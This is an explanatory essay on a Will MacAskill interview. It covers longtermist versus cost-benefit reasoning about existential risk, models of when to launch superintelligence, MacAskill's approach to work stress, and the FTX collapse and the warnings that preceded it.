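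Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermism is a bad guide for governments because it "overshoots". If losing the future would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making to reduce that risk slightly. A government that took this seriously might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and build sealed colonies where people train to restart civilisation. Voters wouldn't accept this. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much safety, because it would justify funding the most effective measures, which would leave less risk for the expensive ones to remove.

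Ord disagreed on the movement's forum. He argued that people can believe everyone matters equally, whatever their race or birthplace, without thinking that a government may demand vast sacrifices for strangers, and that the same is true of future people. He noted that *The Precipice* suggests a long-run spending target of perhaps 1% of world output, which is hardly extreme. The reply was that some longtermist arguments avoid demanding too much, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk each billion dollars has to remove.

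Ord is right that longtermists needn't support extreme policies. But his 1% figure seems to come from a sense of what is reasonable rather than from the value of the future, so a finance ministry would still need something like cost-benefit analysis to decide which projects to fund.

### Where the two views part

A catastrophe that kills everyone is only about 1% worse for people alive today than one that kills 99% of them. A longtermist could consider it far worse, because the 80 million survivors of the smaller catastrophe might rebuild. MacAskill thinks catastrophes that kill 99% are much more likely than extinction, yet when he began his book there was little more than a blog post on whether humanity would recover from one. He says that if the chance of getting back to modern technology is only 50%, this could radically change what longtermists should work on.

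A longtermist therefore has more reason to build refuges, where a small group could survive and start again. Refuges would save few of the people alive now, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build them if citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

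Someone concerned with present lives should also give nuclear war a higher priority than a longtermist would. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that such a war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%.

Longtermist arguments seem to change how people think about extinction. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

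### A future worth surviving for

The difference is greater for the values that shape the future. MacAskill asks Wiblin to suppose that researchers have solved the problem of AI with aims of its own, and then asks whether it matters if the person controlling the AI is MacAskill, Wiblin or Hitler. Some longtermists expect anyone with access to so much intelligence to reflect and reach roughly the right values. Others think it matters enormously who is in charge, because bad values could last indefinitely.

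MacAskill has since made this a large part of his work. In a later 80,000 Hours episode, he says he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, argues that making a surviving civilisation better may matter as much as ensuring its survival.

The first essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, gives an example with numbers close to his own views. In it, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it survives, the future will on average be only 10% as good as the best achievable one. Removing all the risk would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives,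 a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much.

That ratio depends heavily on the 10%, which is a philosophical judgement about how good a future could be. If a typical surviving future were half as good as the best one, the ratio would fall to 4. MacAskill also thinks improving the future is probably harder than preventing disasters, so he claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue on similar grounds that longtermists shouldn't make existential risk their only priority. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that most events with such lasting effects would leave us with less than 10% of what we could have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. That seems right on the usual definition. But classifying these events as existential catastrophes doesn't give someone who cares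 only about people alive today a reason to prevent them, because those people could live long and comfortable lives in a mediocre future without missing what humanity had lost.

### How long should we wait?

In his comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill warned that the direct case could backfire. People who aren't longtermists might realise how much AI could do for them, decide the risk was worth taking and try to speed up AI development.

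In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what that view implies. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

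This simple model only compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models include safety improving over time and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. The best delay in these models is still usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

A longtermist would wait longer, as an example with invented risks shows. Suppose that launching today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that 20 years of safety work would halve that risk. On Bostrom's mortality figures, launching today gives the average person about 1,260 expected years of life. Waiting gives about 820, because roughly four in ten people alive today would die before the launch. But waiting raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 90% to 95%. If other dangers stay low in the meantime, that gain far outweighs the loss for anyone who cares about the next million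 years.

The case for hurrying also depends on how much people value longer lives compared with greater wealth. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) considers AI that brings rapid economic growth but might kill everyone. Less cautious people would accept a 33% chance of that outcome, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption matters less to people who are already well off. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people would accept about 25%.

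Olle Häggström, a critic of AI acceleration, calls it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he says he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he doesn't need longtermism to object. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that caring only about existing people is the correct view, but he thinks it might be part of a more plausible one.

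The direct case justifies spending a lot on AI safety, and often a short pause. A delay of several decades is much harder to defend on these figures without giving some weight to people who haven't been born. Someone could still support such a delay without accepting longtermism in full, because they want humanity to continue for their grandchildren's sake or think that living longer isn't worth gambling with everyone's life.

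## How did MacAskill handle pressure, and how did the episode read after FTX collapsed?

MacAskill was a little burnt out when he spoke with Wiblin in April 2022. He said his pace over the previous four to six months had not been sustainable. He had become obsessed with finishing his book in 2021 and was looking forward to a rest, but he cancelled it to help Nick Beckstead set up the Future Fund. He planned to take some time off the following week. He thought that years of treating work as "a marathon, not a sprint" had left him able to work harder at moments like this.

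### Working without guilt

MacAskill has spoken publicly about having depression as a teenager and as a student. He estimates that he is now five to ten times happier, though the multiple is large partly because his happiness started only a little above zero. He also guesses that he is among the happiest 10% of his peers.

He credits sleep, exercise, meditation and the right medication, along with the way he responds to self-criticism. When he notices he is berating himself for being slow or not clever enough, he puts his mental health at the top of his to-do list, and might take time off, work out or write in a journal. He also asks himself how the last six months have gone, instead of judging himself on one bad day.

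MacAskill first had to stop believing that guilt made him productive. About ten years before the interview, a therapist remarked that he seemed stressed. "Of course I'm stressed. I'm a utilitarian," he replied, meaning he thought he should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing. She told him he would beat himself up whether or not he was trying to do good. He realised she was right, because he had done the same as a teenager who wanted to be a poet. He also learned from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who said he never felt guilty and worked about as many hours as he had averaged in recent months.

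A rule like Karnofsky's is useful because altruists have no natural point at which to stop. Someone who has made a fortune for themselves gains little from earning more and can retire. But an altruist who succeeds gains influence, so each extra hour can do more good and an afternoon off seems harder to justify. MacAskill responded by spending years building friendships outside the movement and by taking up making music, so that he would still have a good life if his work went badly.

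Wiblin says a lot of research shows that being harsh on yourself is counterproductive. In a well-known experiment that supports him, Breines and Chen (2012, *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation*) gave students a difficult vocabulary test, then told one group not to be too hard on themselves, reassured a second group about their intelligence, and told a third group nothing. The first group studied longest for a second test. Ferrari and colleagues (2019, *Self-Compassion Interventions and Psychosocial Outcomes*) combined 27 randomised trials of self-compassion training and found that it reduced self-criticism by 0.56 standard deviations and depression by 0.66, compared with control groups.

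But those trials measured psychological outcomes, such as stress and rumination, not how much people got done. So there is good evidence that people can be kinder to themselves and feel better, and some evidence that they won't slack off. It is harder to prove that self-criticism makes people achieve less, although it clearly does for some. In 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), a compilation that reissues MacAskill's advice, the organisation's former chief executive describes losing the hour before each weekly meeting with his boss to anxiety about not having done enough.

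### The collapse and the courts

Seven months after the interview, MacAskill had far more to cope with than overwork. In November 2022, someone leaked a balance sheet from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX couldn't pay them because it had let Alameda use money it was supposed to hold for them. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

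The Future Fund's team resigned. In their letter, MacAskill, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues called the outcome heartbreaking and apologised that they could no longer support the people they had funded.

The Future Fund named four donors at its launch. Three of them, Wang, Ellison and Singh, pleaded guilty to fraud. A jury convicted the fourth, Bankman-Fried, in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years the following March. He failed to overturn the sentence in June 2026, and was also seeking a pardon from President Trump.

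The judge put customers' losses at $8 billion. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to promise most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, plus interest. Many still missed the rise in crypto prices that followed, and they had to wait years for money they thought they could withdraw at any time.

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that MacAskill co-founded and that housed 80,000 Hours, agreed in December 2023 to return about $27 million to the FTX estate. That was as much as it had received from FTX and the Future Fund in 2022.

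### The interview after November

80,000 Hours had also released an interview with Bankman-Fried in April 2022 (episode 127). After the collapse, Wiblin recorded a new introduction to that episode, and 80,000 Hours linked to his second thoughts about how they had discussed risk (80,000 Hours, 2022). In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), the organisation said it had left up some discussions of Bankman-Fried for transparency and removed links to the Future Fund. It later said it regretted having presented him as a positive example of earning to give (80,000 Hours, 2023).

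It added no such note to the transcript of MacAskill's episode. There, FTX is still a triumph.

The most painful passage to read now is MacAskill's explanation of how he copes. He recalls his talk at MIT, says that Bankman-Fried went on to earn to give and is "doing rather well", and calls this the important impact of his talks. He finds it reassuring that even if he achieves nothing more himself, he will keep doing good through people he has influenced. In his post on funding that May, he asked whether anyone would be berating him if he had never given the talk, meaning that nobody gets criticised for opportunities they miss.

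MacAskill influenced Bankman-Fried, but he was not the only influence. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill says that Bankman-Fried's parents had raised him to judge actions by their consequences. Bankman-Fried was already active on a forum for people interested in utilitarian ethics, which also discussed earning to give. The two men had lunch before the talk, and six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at Jane Street.

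MacAskill's case for long shots, which uses FTX as its main example, assumes that FTX will make either a fortune or nothing. Instead, FTX appeared to succeed, attracted other people's savings and lost them. A calculation that values every failure at zero treats a founder who risks their customers' money the same as one who risks their own career.

Two of MacAskill's remarks about Bankman-Fried read differently after FTX's collapse. He treats their disagreement over caution as a difference in temperament between people who agree remarkably well. He also likes Bankman-Fried's impatience with meetings where everyone wants to fund a project but some still "have concerns" to discuss. That impatience is sensible when there are 1,800 applications to get through, but it's a bad habit in a company that handles other people's money, where a concern may be worth pursuing before anyone knows what decision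 it will affect.

Nearly all the dangers of new money that MacAskill lists for Wiblin concern the people who receive or spend it. He doesn't consider that the donor might be dishonest. His critics that spring mostly worried about grifters deceiving the funders, and their warnings about FTX were that it might lose its value.

The Corolla that MacAskill praised in the May post as a sign of moral commitment was no evidence that FTX kept its customers' deposits separate. Independent directors and audits of where the deposits were would have been much better evidence.

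### The sums without FTX

MacAskill knew that an FTX crash could shrink the available funding, but he argued in the same post that the movement should prepare particularly for having more money than expected, because it could do more good then. This makes sense for deciding which projects to develop, but much less for organisations that have hired staff based on a promised grant, since they suffer if the money disappears.

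Several of his calculations depended on FTX:

- **The return on building the movement.** MacAskill estimated that about $200 million of spending had generated more than $30 billion, a return of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried's and Wang's fortunes alone came to $30 billion, so almost nothing remains without FTX. He said the return looked very good even then, and mentioned another person earning to give who was worth over $1 billion. If that person gave away $1 billion and the movement deserved all the credit, the return would be 5 to 1.
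- **The value of a giving pledge.** Toby Ord had once estimated that each Giving What We Can pledge was worth about $70,000, and some people thought this was too optimistic. MacAskill replied that if Bankman-Fried gave away his fortune and the other 7,000 or so members gave nothing, the average pledge would still be worth $2 million. Without FTX, the same calculation gives zero. That doesn't show that Ord was wrong, only that this was no evidence he was right.
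- **The money to spend each year.** At a 5% return, Bankman-Fried's and Wang's fortunes would yield $1.5 billion a year. MacAskill guessed that the Future Fund might give away $300 million in 2022 and counted the other $1.2 billion as a shortfall. That income never existed.

The average fell from $2 million to nothing when one person turned out to be a fraud, so it was a poor guide to how much to spend on recruiting the next person. MacAskill did say that a few successes would dominate the total. That should have made him less confident in an estimate that relied on one of them, particularly when most of the money was still on paper.

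Part of his argument holds up better. He thought it would be a mistake to treat FTX as a complete fluke, and he expected other very large donors to appear. The pledges from Anthropic's founders suggest he was right about that.

### What had people told him?

In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that people had been raising concerns since 2018. Its journalist drew on documents from the time and interviews with seven people. Sources said MacAskill and Beckstead had repeatedly heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, refused to follow standard business practices and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already reported that people in the movement were discussing his conduct in 2018.

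The warnings came from a dispute at Alameda, where a group of staff told Bankman-Fried they would leave if he didn't. TIME quoted one of them saying that Bankman-Fried kept the firm's money in "one pool". A document from the dispute also accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. It isn't clear how much of this reached MacAskill.

MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he was mainly in touch with the people who left. They said Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to settle for a lower return. He recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried had dated one person at the company, but not the more serious allegations about his relationships. That is hard to reconcile with what TIME's sources said.

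He also says that those who left had stopped warning others by the time FTX was thriving. Some traded on the exchange, and one kept most of his life savings there. They thought either that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. A former Alameda employee writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who quit before FTX existed couldn't have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda, although they did know things about Bankman-Fried's character.

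This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MacAskill must have known about the fraud, but a weaker defence of his judgement. A man whose former colleagues had called him reckless was a poor choice of moral example, and it was possible to see that without foreseeing a crime. Investors were enthusiastic about FTX because they expected it to make money, which had little to do with whether those colleagues were right.

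Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures didn't publish the full report, and some members of the movement still wanted a public account of who had heard the warnings and how they responded.

### MacAskill's own account

MacAskill condemned the fraud within days. Bankman-Fried had gained goodwill from effective altruism, and Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) quoted MacAskill as saying, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote that ambition "in no way justifies fraud". He had thought people were unlikely to misuse the movement's ideas to cause harm, but admitted he was probably wrong.

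For more than a year afterwards, he said little in public about what had happened. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, a post from April 2024, he explains that his lawyers had advised him not to speak. He had a post ready in March 2023, but Mintz warned that publishing it might influence witnesses, and came close to saying it would resign if he went ahead. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decision would have been.

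One reader defended the silence as ordinary crisis management. Another replied that organisations following that approach also quickly remove everyone close to the scandal, fairly or not. This second reader argued that if the movement rejected such removals as unfair, it owed people a credible investigation instead. That seems right, because legal advice can explain why one person kept quiet, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether to trust the institutions around him.

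MacAskill describes himself as having been in "a pretty bad headspace" after the collapse, and says talking about it in 2024 still felt like touching an open wound. He tells Clearer Thinking that he wondered whether he was "just an utter moron" and searched his memory for signs he had missed. He found two. In mid-2022, Bankman-Fried had said he would give less than planned, though still around $100 million over the next year. That September, MacAskill learned from the writer Michael Lewis that FTX was trying to raise money from Saudi investors. He asked Singh whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no.

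He felt somewhat better when he learned that Lewis, who had extraordinary access to FTX, hadn't noticed anything either, and that employees close to the top had kept large sums on the exchange. This resembles the method he described to Wiblin of answering a harsh thought with wider evidence. The method works well when the thought is that he has had a slow day, but this thought might have been partly true, so he also had to work out what he should have done differently.

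In August 2022, he had told Ferriss, in *Will MacAskill of Effective Altruism Fame*, that he stayed positive through "low standards". He would feel indifferent if he left the world no better or worse than he found it, and he treated any further good as a bonus. That standard is comforting for someone confident of having done more good than harm, but after FTX collapsed in November, he had to ask how much of the harm to count against himself.

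### Did the advice encourage the fraud?

Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's other main donor, thought its ideas had either encouraged Bankman-Fried or given him a convenient excuse. He wrote that "either is bad," Fortune reported.

There is some evidence for this. In 2012, Bankman-Fried wrote about the idea of stealing to give. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, recalls him saying in an interview that he would bet the whole world on a gamble with a slightly positive expected value. 80,000 Hours had promoted its episode with him by telling readers to prefer a 10% chance of donating $15 billion over a certain $1 billion. The gamble yields $1.5 billion on average, but it is the better choice only if the last billion does as much good as the first and losing harms nobody else. A group that admires this kind of reasoning will tend to reward the people who take it furthest.

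MacAskill doubts that Bankman-Fried calculated that fraud would do the most good. He had wondered if a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud would emerge at the trial, but nothing like that did. He draws on *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime in which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argues that executives who commit fraud have rarely thought it through. Their victims are distant, the harm comes later, and nobody around them objects. MacAskill puts more weight on hubris, which he thinks grew as Bankman-Fried's gambles kept paying off.

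He also points out that the fraud was a terrible bet by utilitarian standards. That is weaker evidence, because people who make terrible bets often think the odds are good. He accepts that the ideas may have had an indirect effect, by making Bankman-Fried think too little about what could go wrong or feel that his good works entitled him to break rules.

The interview can't have caused any of this, since Bankman-Fried had founded FTX three years earlier. MacAskill didn't recommend anything like it either. He tells Wiblin several times that ambitious people must avoid doing harm, and stealing from customers plainly breaks that rule.

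But he was thinking of harm done by the projects themselves, and his remedy was to consult others and follow the majority. That can restrain a grant applicant, because a funder can refuse to pay, but it does much less to restrain the funder, especially when the people best placed to object depend on the funder's money.
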